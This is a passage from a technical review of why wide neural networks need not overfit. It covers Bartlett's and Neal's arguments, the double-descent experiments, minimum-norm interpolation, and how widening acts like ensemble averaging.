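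A bound on overfitting need not depend on the width because a wide network with small weights is close to some narrow network. Suppose the magnitudes of a network's output weights add up to A and its hidden units give values between −1 and 1. We can build a network of k units by drawing from the hidden units at random k times, choosing each with a probability proportional to the magnitude of its output weight. Each drawn unit gets an output weight of magnitude A/k with its original sign, and the constant c stays the same. On average, the new network's output equals the original's, and the expected squared difference at any input is at most A²/k. If A is 2, some network of 100 units is therefore within a root-mean-square distance of 0.2 of the original, even if the original has a million units. Bartlett uses a lemma of this kind in his proof.

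Bartlett noted that the result supports weight decay and early stopping, since both aim to fit the data while keeping the weights small. It also fits with the larger weights that Caruana and colleagues found after conjugate gradient. But the theorem covers only classification, and its numerical values are too weak to choose a network. In the detailed version, the last term is

√( (2/n) × [F ln(50 × 2.718n/F) log₂(1250n) + ln(4/δ)] )

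where F is the fat-shattering dimension at a margin of γ/16 and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Even if F is only 1 and δ is 0.05, this is about 1.8 for 100 examples and 0.7 for 1,000, and random guessing already achieves an error rate of 0.5. The theorem shows that a large number of units need not be harmful in itself, which is a weaker claim than that a particular wide network will predict well.

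### Neal's infinitely wide networks

Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto (not the Neal who wrote *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*), reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before seeing any data. The data turn the prior into a posterior distribution, and the prediction is an average over all the networks in the posterior, each counted in proportion to its probability. Neal (1994) pointed out that a prior over weights has no direct meaning and matters only through the distribution over functions that it produces.

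Suppose that the output weights are independent with mean zero and standard deviation σₐ, and that the constant c has mean zero and standard deviation σ_c. Before seeing any data, the variance of the network's output at an input x is

σ_c² + m × σₐ² × (average squared value of a hidden unit at x)

If σₐ stays the same, this variance grows with the width m, and a very wide network produces wildly large outputs. But if σₐ = ω/√m for some fixed ω, the variance becomes

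σ_c² + ω² × (average squared value of a hidden unit at x)

which does not depend on the width. In lecture slides, Neal (2012), in *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*, compared random functions from a network with one hidden unit and σₐ = 4 with random functions from a network with 100 units and σₐ = 0.4.

As m grows, the output becomes a sum of many small independent contributions, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a normal distribution. The outputs at any finite set of inputs likewise approach a joint normal distribution, so the limit is a kind of random function called a Gaussian process. When its mean is zero, the covariance between its values at each pair of inputs determines it completely.

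This makes it possible to predict with an infinitely wide network. Suppose the prior variance of the function is 1 everywhere, the noise variance is 0.04, and the covariance between the function's values at two inputs is 0.5. If we observe y at one input, the best prediction at the other is 0.5y/1.04, or about 0.48y. With n observations, the same calculation uses an n-by-n table of covariances. In *Computing with infinite networks* (1996), Williams worked out the covariance formula for certain priors and hidden units, so the time needed to compute these predictions depends on the number of data points, not the number of units.

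Since the prior over functions approaches a limit as the network widens, Neal concluded that there is "no need to limit the size of the network" to avoid overfitting. The smoothness of the functions depends mainly on the scale of the input weights. In the slides, larger input weights make the functions more wiggly when the network is wide. The type of hidden unit also affects whether the functions are smooth or jagged in the limit.

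Neal also objected to the idea that a small data set calls for a simple model. In a comment on the blog post *Against parsimony, again* (2005), Neal wrote that the best predictor is likely to be simple when data are limited, but that this is no reason to believe the true relationship is simple. The average of many complex functions can be much simpler than a typical one of them. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) makes the related point that the effect of model size on the error depends closely on the prior over the weights, and that measures such as the VC dimension leave out this prior.

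Neal's argument assumes a reasonable prior and predictions averaged over the posterior, whereas ordinary training produces one network. Weight decay is the nearest equivalent to the prior, because a penalty of λ times the squared weight corresponds to a normal prior with variance proportional to 1/λ. To follow Neal's scaling, the penalty on the output weights has to grow in proportion to the width, so it should be ten times stronger for 100 units than for 10. If λ stays the same as the network widens, the implied prior allows functions with larger and larger values.

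Neal and Bartlett also mean different things by small weights. Neal's scaling keeps the sum of the squared output weights roughly constant as the network widens, while Bartlett's theorem needs a limit on the sum of their magnitudes. With Neal's scaling and ω = 4, the sum of magnitudes averages about 3.2√m, which is 32 for 100 units and 320 for 10,000. Bartlett's guarantee therefore gets steadily worse as the network widens, although the prior over functions hardly changes.

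### Student networks larger than their teacher

In *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996) generated the data from a "teacher" network with 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and random weights, so that they would know how many hidden units the true function needs. They trained "student" networks with 10 to 50 hidden units on the teacher's outputs, using 500,000 updates, ten random starts for each size, and no weight decay or early stopping. Every student could in principle match the teacher exactly, so any hidden units beyond ten were unnecessary.

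Students with 30 units had the lowest average test error with 200 training points, and students with 40 units did best with 2,000 or 20,000. The 200-point case bears most directly on overfitting, because even the 10-unit student had 221 weights, more than the number of training points. All the students predicted poorly in that case, and those with 5 to 9 units did even worse. When Lawrence and colleagues added a small amount of noise to the 200 training inputs, 40 units did best.

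The larger students did better mainly because they were easier to train. No student reached zero training error, but on average the larger ones came closer. Lawrence and colleagues expected that extra units would make predictions worse if the 10-unit students could be trained to zero error. They also expected the advantage of large networks to disappear with enough random starts. For some data sets, the advantage was smaller when they compared the best of the ten runs instead of the average. They still thought it desirable to find the solution with the fewest weights, and suggested that training a large network and then pruning it might find one.

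In one experiment by Lawrence and colleagues, the teacher had weights of up to 20 in magnitude and the students had 20,000 training points. The students' weights were smaller on average than the teacher's, and wider students had smaller weights. This is the kind of shrinkage that Bartlett's and Neal's arguments depend on, and it happened without any penalty on the weights. But a preference for smooth functions helps only when the true function is fairly smooth. When Lawrence and colleagues made the target function more complicated by raising the limit on the teacher's weights from 1 to 10, the students' solutions became significantly worse.

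Lawrence and colleagues also trained networks to recognise ten people from 50 photographs, five of each person. The networks had 6 to 14 hidden units and 7,810 to 18,210 weights. The largest network had the lowest test error, even with 364 weights per training image. Training all the networks for twice as long did not significantly change the results. But even the smallest network had 156 weights per image, so the experiment compares only over-parameterised networks.

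### A test of Occam's razor on Iris flowers

Lawrence and colleagues argued that their results do not contradict Occam's razor. The razor applies to equally good solutions, and the larger networks usually predicted better only when they also fitted the training data better. Wang, Quek and colleagues therefore compared networks of different sizes with the same validation error in *Optimal Size of a Feedforward Neural Network*.

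They used the standard Iris data set, which has measurements of 150 flowers from three species. They put half of the flowers in a training set, a quarter in a validation set and a quarter in a test set. For each size from 2 to 15 hidden units, they trained networks from 100 random starts on each of three random splits of the data. They did this with both gradient descent with an adaptive step size and the faster Levenberg–Marquardt method, for a total of 8,400 training runs. In each run, they stopped training at the lowest validation error. They then grouped the networks by validation error and, within each group, plotted test error against the number of hidden units.

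If smaller networks predict better when other things are equal, test error should rise with size within each group. Wang and colleagues found no trend with either training method and concluded that Occam's razor does not apply to neural networks. They mention similar results on other data sets but show only the Iris results.

The test is much weaker than you would expect from the number of runs. The validation set had only about 37 flowers, so each mistake changes the validation error by 2.7 percentage points. The groups in the plots, from 3% to 16%, correspond roughly to one to six misclassified flowers. Networks of quite different quality can easily end up in the same group. A network with a true error rate of 2% has a 36% chance of misclassifying exactly one of 37 flowers, and one with a rate of 5% has a 29% chance.

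The test sets were just as small. The 100 random starts average out differences due to the starting weights, but all of them use the same three splits, so an unusual flower may count against nearly every network. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 3% and 5%, with a separate test sample for each network size, we would need about 1,500 flowers per size, ten times the whole data set. A difference this large could have been present without showing up in the plots.

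Matching networks on validation error also makes it hard to detect an effect of the number of hidden units. If the validation set were very large, a network's validation error would almost equal its test error, and the number of units could add no information. The number of units can help predict test error only when validation error is a rough measure of it, and then a small test set is unlikely to show the difference. The counting argument for small networks concerns networks that fit the training data equally well, so a direct test would compare those networks without using a validation set to choose between them.

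The range of sizes is also narrow. With four inputs and three outputs, the networks had 19 to 123 weights. There were 75 training flowers with three outputs each, so the rule of thumb gives an interpolation threshold of 225 weights, or about 28 hidden units. The experiment therefore covers only sizes at which classical theory predicts fairly mild overfitting, and early stopping reduces it further. Its results are good evidence that the choice between 5 and 15 units makes no large difference on an easy classification problem when training is stopped using a validation set.

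## The case that wider networks generalise better

Caruana and colleagues found that small weights and early stopping can keep spare hidden units from doing much harm. Several later groups found that test error often kept falling as the hidden layer grew, even when they trained networks to fit every training example without weight decay or early stopping. If this holds generally, the smallest network that fits the data is a poor choice, because a wider one that fits equally well will predict better.

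### Widening past zero training error

For *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014), Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro trained networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks). They shrank every image to 100 pixels and trained on 50,000 digits and 40,000 photographs.

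On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error, but test error kept falling as the networks got wider. It did not rise even when the networks had more weights than training images, which takes 455 hidden units in this design. The traditional view predicts that test error should rise beyond 32 units, because a wider network could not fit the training data any better.

The 32-unit network had only 3,520 weights, while the rule of thumb from the first section, data points times outputs, puts the interpolation threshold at 500,000. That rule assumes that training must match ten target numbers for each image exactly, as squared error requires. Classifying an image correctly is much easier, because the network only needs to give the right digit the largest of its ten outputs. A classifier can therefore reach zero training error long before it is over-parameterised.

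Extra units might have helped because 32 units were too few to represent the true rule. To rule this out, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a network with 4 hidden units (16 for the photographs) on all the images, then changed every label that disagreed with its output, so that a 4-unit network could represent the true rule for the digits exactly. When they trained new networks on 2,000 of the relabeled images, the test error still fell with width after the training error had reached zero, including when they gave 5% of the images random labels. In a separate test with the original labels, weight decay lowered the test error slightly but did not change the pattern.

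Neyshabur and colleagues also tried conjugate gradient and saw almost the same behaviour, whereas Caruana and colleagues had found that this method overfits. Caruana's experiment fitted 20 noisy points on a curve and Neyshabur's fitted thousands of labelled images, so they differ too much to show why the results disagree. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that something other than the number of units limits what training produces, and they suspected the size of the weights.

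### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how well networks can fit random labels. They randomised the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and trained several networks without changing the training settings. Two were plain networks with hidden layers of 512 units. AlexNet and Inception are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The table shows the results without weight decay or altered copies of the images.

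| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.5% | 99.3% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.4% | 100% |
| AlexNet (small) | 1,387,786 | 76.1% | 99.8% |
| Inception (small) | 1,649,402 | 85.8% | 100% |

All four networks also fitted the true training labels perfectly. Training on random labels took longer by only a small factor and gave a test accuracy of about 10%, the same as guessing.

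This weakens one defence of the counting argument, which is that its guarantees require a small class of functions, but training reaches only a small part of a large class. If training could produce only a small fraction of the possible labelings, a random labeling would almost certainly fall outside that fraction, and the training error would stay high. Sterkenburg and colleagues also conclude that the class is not simple even in the effective sense, yet the networks predict well on natural data. Guarantees based on the size of the class therefore cannot explain Inception's 85.8%.

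Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer of n rectified linear units and 2n + d weights can give any n points any labels. The construction has three steps:

1. Choose a direction in which no two points have the same position, and use it as the input weights of every hidden unit. This takes d weights.
2. Order the points along that direction and choose the n offsets so that the first unit switches on before the first point, the second unit between the first and second points, and so on.
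3. Choose the n output weights in order. Only the first unit is active at the first point, so its output weight fixes the output there. The second output weight then corrects the output at the second point without disturbing the first, and the rest follow in the same way.

Fitting 100 points exactly in this way takes 100 units and 201 weights when there is a single input. With many inputs, such as the pixels of an image, the network would use only the image's position along one arbitrary direction, so it would usually predict badly despite fitting the training data exactly.

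The random-label experiment is weaker evidence about width than its fame suggests, because it did not vary the width of any one design. It shows that a network that can fit noise can still predict well. In the table, accuracy depends far more on the kind of network than on the number of weights. The plain network with three hidden layers has more weights than Inception but is 33 percentage points less accurate. Weight decay made little difference to the network with one hidden layer, which scored 50.4% with it and 50.5% without.

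### The double-descent curve, region by region

Belkin and colleagues combined the traditional U-shaped curve and the newer results in a single account. Their clearest example is a network with one hidden layer whose input weights are random and fixed, so training sets only the output weights. This makes the problem linear, and when many exact fits exist, the minimum-norm solution is easy to compute. They trained such networks on 10,000 MNIST images and plotted the errors against the number of units.

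With far fewer units than images, the training and test errors are close together, and extra units lower both. As the number of units approaches 10,000, the training error falls towards zero but the test error rises. To remove the last training errors, the fit has to use features that are weak in the data, which is overfitting in the traditional view.

At 10,000 units an exact fit to the training data first became possible. There was essentially only one such fit, and with it the network classified new digits no better than chance. Beyond 10,000 units the training error stayed at zero, but the test error fell again and ended up below its lowest value before the peak. An infinitely wide network, which could be computed directly, beat every finite one. The paper's explanation for the second descent is that a wider layer offers exact fits with smaller output weights.

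Polynomials have a threshold of the same kind. The order-20 polynomial that Caruana and colleagues fitted to 21 points is exactly at this threshold. In a blog post accompanying their paper *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) used gradient descent to fit a polynomial of degree 1,000. It passed through all the training points and still followed the true curve quite closely. High-order polynomials thus have a bad reputation partly because people stop at the threshold, where the fit to the true curve is worst.

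The evidence is less clear for ordinary networks, in which training sets all the weights. In Belkin and colleagues' runs on 4,000 digits, the test error peaked near the threshold, but the training method also changed there. Below the threshold, each network started from the trained weights of a smaller one, and the step size shrank during training. Above it, each network started from random weights and kept a fixed step size. This change could partly explain the peak. When networks of every width started from random weights, the results varied much more and the training error no longer fell steadily as width increased, but the peak was still visible.

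Belkin and colleagues suggest why people had overlooked the curve. Statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features or added regularisation, which flattens the peak. People who trained neural networks usually stopped early, which has a similar effect. The peak is also narrow, so someone who tries only a few widths can miss it and conclude that larger networks are simply better.

### Width, training time and the moving threshold

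Nakkiran and colleagues looked for double descent in the kinds of network that practitioners used in 2019. They varied the width of convolutional networks by changing the number of filters. For transformers, the design behind language models, they changed the length of the vector that represents each word. They trained most of the image networks for 4,000 passes through the data or 500,000 gradient steps.

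The best-known experiment in "Deep Double Descent" (Nakkiran et al., 2019) trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 after 15% of the training images were given wrong labels. As the network widened, the test error fell, rose to a peak where the network could barely fit the training data, and fell again up to the standard width of 64 filters in the first layer. With correct labels on CIFAR-10, the peak shrank to a plateau. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, a peak appeared even without added label noise.

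The position of the peak depended on the training data as well as the number of weights. Adding wrong labels or randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images made the data harder to fit and moved the peak to wider networks. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore defined the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure as the largest number of examples that it can fit with close to zero training error, on average. This depends on the width, the training time and the data. They conjectured that increasing the complexity lowers the test error when the complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, n, and may raise or lower the test error when the complexity is close to n.

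The conjecture is hard to refute because it does not define "well below" or "well above". Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what determines the width of the critical region and that they chose their cutoff for "close to zero", 10%, by trial. The strongest support for the conjecture is that it led them to look for double descent in two other places.

Training time also affects test error, since a network that trains for longer can fit more examples. With wrong labels in the data, the test error of wide networks fell, rose around the time they fit the data almost exactly, and then fell again. With 10% wrong labels, the error could end lower than its first minimum. Medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the data, followed the traditional U-shaped curve and did best when training stopped early. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found a similar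 division on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. The test error fell a second time during training only in convolutional networks with at least about 15 filters in the first layer.

The other was the number of training examples. As the training set grows, the threshold moves towards larger networks, so the same network can go from well past the threshold to right at it.

A linear model shows how this raises the error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls linear regression without a penalty one of the cleanest solvable examples of double descent. Suppose a model has d weights, the inputs are independent with a standard normal distribution, and the squares of the true weights add up to 1. Training picks the minimum-norm solution if there are many exact fits and the least-squares fit otherwise. With n training points and noise variance σ², the expected squared distance from the true function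 is

(1 − n/d) + σ² n/(d − n − 1) if n is below d − 1

σ² d/(n − d − 1) if n is above d + 1

The term 1 − n/d is the share of the true weights that lies in directions the data do not cover, and the other terms come from fitting the noise. For d = 100 and σ² = 0.04, this gives:

| Training points | Error from directions not covered | Error from fitting noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
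| 80 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 105 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 150 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Going from 80 points to 105 nearly triples the error. With 80 points, the model has 20 more weights than points, so it can fit every point without large weights. With 95 points it has only five more, and fitting the noise exactly takes large weights that make predictions worse elsewhere. With 150 points an exact fit is impossible, and the noise mostly averages out.

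Nakkiran and colleagues saw the same effect in transformers that translated German into English. For some widths, training on 18,000 sentences instead of 4,000 made the test loss worse. The effect was milder for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where four times as many images did not help over a range of widths. Far from the threshold on either side, more data lowered the error as usual.

Most of these effects disappeared when they stopped training each network at the point where its test error was lowest. The exception was ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with correct labels, where test error still peaked at an intermediate width. They found no case in which more data hurt when training stopped there. Someone who stops training near that point can therefore widen the network or collect more data with little risk of hitting the peak.

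### Forerunners since 1989

Parts of the double-descent curve were published thirty years before it was named. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a 1989 experiment by Vallet, Cailton and Refregier on artificial data. They fitted linear classifiers by the minimum-norm method and plotted the error against the number of training examples, so the first published example varied the amount of data rather than the model. Manfred Opper and colleagues soon proved that, for certain very large linear models, the error falls as one moves away from the point where the number of examples equals the number of weights.

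In 1998, Marina Skurichina and Robert Duin showed that adding purely random features to a linear classifier at the threshold could improve its predictions. Two years later, Duin published curves from real data, plotted against the number of features, that look much like those of Belkin and colleagues.

Some methods in these older studies showed no peak. The error of a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin, changed smoothly with the number of features. So the peak depends on how a method fits the data as well as on the number of weights. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) cites later work by Belkin and others in which the curve can have any number of peaks, depending on the data and the training method.

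### Recent curves with and without a peak

Much of the evidence for wide networks comes from experiments in which test error falls as width grows, without the peak that defines double descent. Johannsen (2026, *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*) trained networks with three equally wide hidden layers on 10,000 MNIST images, using five random starts for each width and no explicit regularisation. Test accuracy rose from 89.7% with 8 units per layer to 95.4% with 32 and 96.7% with 128, then stayed level, at 96.8% with 1,024.

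The networks first fitted all the training images at 32 units per layer. Most of the gain from 8 to 128 units therefore came while wider networks were still fitting the training data better, which no one disputes. Widening the layers from 32 to 128 units cut the test error further, from 4.6% to 3.3%, although the fit was already perfect. The test error had no visible peak at 32 units, or between 64 and 128 units, where the number of weights passes 100,000 (the number of training images times the number of outputs). The measured curve falls and then flattens, though Johannsen describes the result as consistent with double descent.

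Johannsen also reports a peak for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, at 8 filters. That network was far from an exact fit, classifying only 45.8% of its training images correctly, and its test accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 17.5 percentage points. Unstable training is a more likely cause of the peak than double descent. Once networks were wide enough to fit the training data exactly, test accuracy rose from 65.8% with 32 filters to 72.0% with 96. But the same 32-filter design reached about 84.7% in Johannsen's comparison of training methods, so some other difference in the training set-up raised accuracy about three times as much as tripling the width did.

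Other replications are more convincing. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026), in *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, and the test error fell steadily with width once the networks fitted the training data. Kim and colleagues found a full double descent in regression with one-hidden-layer networks. On CIFAR-10 without added label noise, *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found a small peak in test error for convolutional networks where Nakkiran and colleagues had mostly seen a plateau, and suggested that mislabeled images in the dataset caused the peak.

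*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that the peak in test error is usually missing from studies of how language models and image transformers improve with size, perhaps because early stopping and similar practices remove it. The paper adds that the number of weights may be a poor measure of complexity.

These experiments show that widening a hidden layer past an exact fit need not raise the test error and often lowers it. They do not isolate the reason, because a wider network trained with the same step size also learns at a different speed and often reaches a lower training loss. The evidence is also limited because most of it comes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are classification problems with tens of thousands of examples and few wrong labels. Regression on noisy measurements has been tested much less, with less favourable results. Kim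 and colleagues' best wide network only roughly tied with one of 16 units, and in the comparisons by Karakasis and Sidiropoulos, neural networks overfitted more readily than a rival method built from smooth piecewise polynomials.

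## Why extra hidden units can lower the error

We can calculate exactly what extra units do in the kind of network used in Belkin and colleagues' digit experiment. Its hidden layer is random and fixed, so training the network amounts to a linear regression on the hidden units' outputs.

### The smallest exact fit

With more output weights than training points, many settings of the weights fit the data exactly. For example, if the only training point has a target of 1 and two hidden units both output 1 at that point, any two output weights that add up to 1 fit exactly, including 0.5 and 0.5, 1.5 and −0.5, or 101 and −100. Because the units have the same output there, each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. Starting from 0 and 0, it reaches 0.5 and 0.5, which has the smallest sum of squares of all the exact fits. Starting from 1 and −1, it reaches 1.5 and −0.5.

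The argument extends to any linear model. Each gradient descent step changes the weights by a combination of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero always remain such a combination. Only one exact fit has this form. Every other exact fit is this one plus a component at right angles to all the training inputs, so it has a larger norm by Pythagoras' theorem. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument to show that gradient descent from zero, with a small enough step size, converges to the minimum-norm solution. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) points out that from any other start, it converges to the exact fit closest to the starting weights.

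Adding hidden units cannot increase the smallest sum of squared output weights that fits the data exactly, because the old fit still works if the new output weights are zero. Usually, a fit that uses all the units has a smaller sum. For example, suppose m units are exact copies of one another and their output weights must add up to 1. The sum of squares is smallest when each weight is 1/m, which gives m × 1/m² = 1/m, or 0.1 for 10 copies and 0.02 for 50.

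The smaller norm brings no benefit in this example, because the network computes the same function for every m. The sum of the weights' magnitudes, the quantity in Bartlett's theorem, also stays at 1. Extra units can help only if they differ from the old ones. Suppose all m units output 1 at the training point, but at some other input their outputs scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The minimum-norm solution still gives each unit a weight of 1/m, so it fits the training point exactly, and its prediction at the other input is the average of the units' outputs. The standard deviation of that prediction is 1 with one unit, 0.32 with 10 and 0.14 with 50, because the differences between units cancel out in the average.

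### The peak, in numbers

Hastie and colleagues worked out the error of the minimum-norm solution when the inputs to the regression are independent with variance 1. Let g be the number of weights divided by the number of training points, σ² the noise variance, and r² the sum of the squared true weights. When both numbers are large, the variance of the fit is

σ² g/(1 − g) if g is below 1

σ²/(g − 1) if g is above 1

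The squared bias is zero below the threshold and r²(1 − 1/g) above it. These are the large-sample versions of the formulas that described a fixed model with a growing data set, except that here the data set stays the same size and the model grows. The last two columns of the table use r² = 1 and σ² = 0.2.

| Weights per training point (g) | Variance | Squared bias | Total error | Sum of squared fitted weights |
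|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 × σ² | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 × σ² | 0 | 1.80 | 2.80 |
| 1.1 | 10 × σ² | 0.09 × r² | 2.09 | 2.91 |
| 2 | 1 × σ² | 0.50 × r² | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.11 × σ² | 0.90 × r² | 0.92 | 0.12 |

Beyond the threshold, the fit can spread the noise over more and more weights, so the variance falls.

The bias rises because the directions that the data cover contain only 1/g of the true weights on average. With ten weights per point, the fit misses 90% of the true function. Its weights are the smallest in the table, but its error is 0.92, hardly better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. The lowest error beyond the threshold is 0.69, at g = 1.8, and a model with half as many weights as points does much better.

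This makes wide networks look worse than they are, because each extra weight in the model comes with a new input, independent of all the others, that accounts for its own part of the true function. Widening a hidden layer adds no inputs and leaves the true function unchanged. The new units compute further functions of the same inputs and overlap with the old ones.

Hastie and colleagues therefore also studied versions closer to a network. In one, the true function depends partly on inputs that the model leaves out, so adding inputs can lower the bias as well as the variance. The lowest error can lie beyond the threshold if the signal is stronger than the noise and the model leaves out enough of the relevant inputs, though the error rises again when the model becomes very large. In another, the inputs are noisy readings of a few underlying variables that determine y, so each new input gives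 more information about the same variables. For instance, if each reading has noise variance 1, the average of 10 readings has noise variance 0.1 and the average of 50 has 0.02. For natural settings of this version, the error falls steadily beyond the threshold and is lowest with infinitely many inputs. This version is the closest analogue of a hidden layer, because hidden units also all respond to the same few inputs.

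### Directions that never move

The formulas above describe training that has run to the end. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, followed the error during training. For one independent direction in a linear model, let s² again measure how strongly the inputs vary, w* be the true weight, w₀ the starting weight, and f the fraction of the least-squares value that training has reached, which grows with s² and the training time. The expected squared error of the weight is then

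(w* − w₀)² (1 − f)² + (σ²/s²) f²

The first term shrinks as the network learns the signal in a given direction, and the second grows as the network learns the noise there. The second term is largest in the weakest directions.

If s² is zero, f stays at zero and the weight never changes. The inputs at n training points span at most n directions, so once m exceeds n, a layer with m units has at least m − n of these frozen directions. Adding 1,000 units past that point adds 1,000 frozen directions, while the number of directions in which the network can fit noise is still at most n. This is one reason the number of weights is a poor measure of how much a wide network can overfit.

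Frozen weights keep their starting values, which add random amounts to every prediction. When the noise is low, the error beyond the threshold is roughly (1 − n/m) times the sum of the variances of the true weights and the starting weights, so starting weights as large as the true ones double the error compared with starting at zero. Small starting weights matter far more in wide networks than in narrow ones, because training eventually replaces the starting values in a narrow network.

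The remaining n directions also become safer as the layer widens. For independent inputs scaled to variance 1/m, the smallest non-zero s² is about

(1 − √(n/m))²

In the weakest direction, s² is about 0.002 with 1.1 units per training point, 0.09 with 2 and 0.47 with 10. After long training, the noise causes a squared error of σ²/s² in that direction, or about 460σ², 12σ² and 2σ² respectively. Advani and Saxe measured the outputs of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 random rectified linear units on 1,000 examples and found approximately the same pattern among the weak directions, whose values came closest to zero with 1,000 units.

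The calculation also explains why fitting random labels took only slightly longer than fitting the true ones in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Late in training, the time needed to reach a small training error grows only with the logarithm of the noise. With ten hidden units per training point and a target training error of 0.01 times the variance of the true weights, raising the noise variance from 0.1 to 10 times the variance of the true weights makes training take about 1.7 times as long.

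Advani and Saxe then simulated networks with a fixed random hidden layer of 1 to 16,326 units. They trained each one on 300 examples from a teacher network with 15 inputs and 30 hidden units, with noise as strong as the signal. Long training raised the error most near 300 units, as the theory predicts. When they stopped training each network at its best moment, the widest one had the lowest error. But when they trained much longer, the best width was about 60 units, well below the number of examples. With little noise, the widest networks did best even without early stopping.

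Frozen directions and stronger weak directions therefore explain why the error falls from its peak, but they don't ensure that it falls below the best error of a small network. Whether it does depends on the noise and on when training stops. The same was true when Advani and Saxe trained both layers. The peak moved to about 19 units, or roughly 300 weights at 16 per unit. After long training, the best network had about 5 units, but a network with 34,430 units did well when training stopped at the ideal time.

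### Widening as a form of averaging

Two networks with random hidden layers predict differently even when trained on the same data, because their hidden units are drawn separately. Averaging the predictions of K such networks leaves the expected prediction unchanged and divides the variance due to the random draw by K. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* and later work used this to study averages of ordinary networks trained from different random starting weights.

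Widening has nearly the same effect. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, considered minimum-norm fits with more random units than training points. They proved that the average prediction over all possible draws of the units is the same function at every such width, and that it equals the prediction of an infinitely wide network. It follows that

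expected error at width m = error of the infinitely wide network + variance due to the random draw

Only the last term depends on m. In this kind of network, the second descent therefore comes entirely from removing random differences between draws, and no finite layer beyond the threshold can have a lower average error than the infinite one. The theorem needs only mild conditions on the units. Rectified linear units narrowly fail one of these conditions, but smooth curves arbitrarily close to rectified linear units satisfy it.

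For units whose outputs follow a normal distribution, the variance due to the draw is proportional to 1/(m − n − 1), where m is the number of units and n is the number of training points. With 100 training points, going from 110 units to 440 cuts this variance by a factor of 38, while averaging four networks of 110 units cuts it by a factor of 4. Far from the threshold, the two methods have almost the same effect. Going from 1,000 units to 4,000 cuts the variance by a factor of 4.3, while averaging four networks of 1,000 units cuts it by a factor of 4.

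Dern and colleagues also tested ordinary networks on 12,000 records of Californian house prices. Averaging several networks, each with layers of 256 units, gave roughly the same error as using a single network with the same total number of weights. Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, showed that with a fixed total number of random units and the best weight decay, one large network is never worse than several smaller ones. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, splitting the units made little difference until the number in each small network fell to about the number of training images.

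For trained networks, Neal and colleagues proved a bound rather than a formula. Under simplifying assumptions about training, the variance from the random starting weights is at most a constant times L²/N, where N is the number of weights and L is the most the prediction can change per unit change in the trained weights. The variance approaches zero as the network grows if L grows more slowly than √N.

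In experiments, this variance falls as width grows, but the fall doesn't always account for all of the improvement in test error. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019), the variance of the output fell in proportion to 1/width. When predictions were averaged over many networks, the test error was essentially the same at every width, as one would expect from Dern and colleagues' theorem. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023), however, reports that averages of eight wide six-layer convolutional networks still did better on CIFAR-10 than averages of eight narrow ones, so width also reduced the bias. The wide networks also learned faster, and their predictions varied more at a given time in training but less at a given training accuracy.

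The amount of data also matters. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022), deep networks learned simple polynomials, and with enough data every finite network did worse than its infinite-width limit because of variance from the random initial weights. The sample size at which this began grew only as the square root of the width, so a network four times as wide could use only twice as much data before falling behind. Averaging the predictions of a few networks is enough to check for this variance. For an 18-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) found little further gain from averaging more than three networks, though the networks had made only two passes through the data.

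### More units at the best weight decay

The results so far mostly concern exact fits, which perform badly near the threshold. Weight decay can remove the peak. Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More Is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, proved that if one chooses the best weight decay for each width, extra random units never raise the expected test error. Let E(n, m, λ) be that error with n training points, m random hidden units and weight decay λ. If n′ is at least n and m′ is at least m, then

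lowest E(n′, m′, λ) over all λ ≤ lowest E(n, m, λ) over all λ

The inequality is strict if either number actually increases and the true function has some part that the network can learn.

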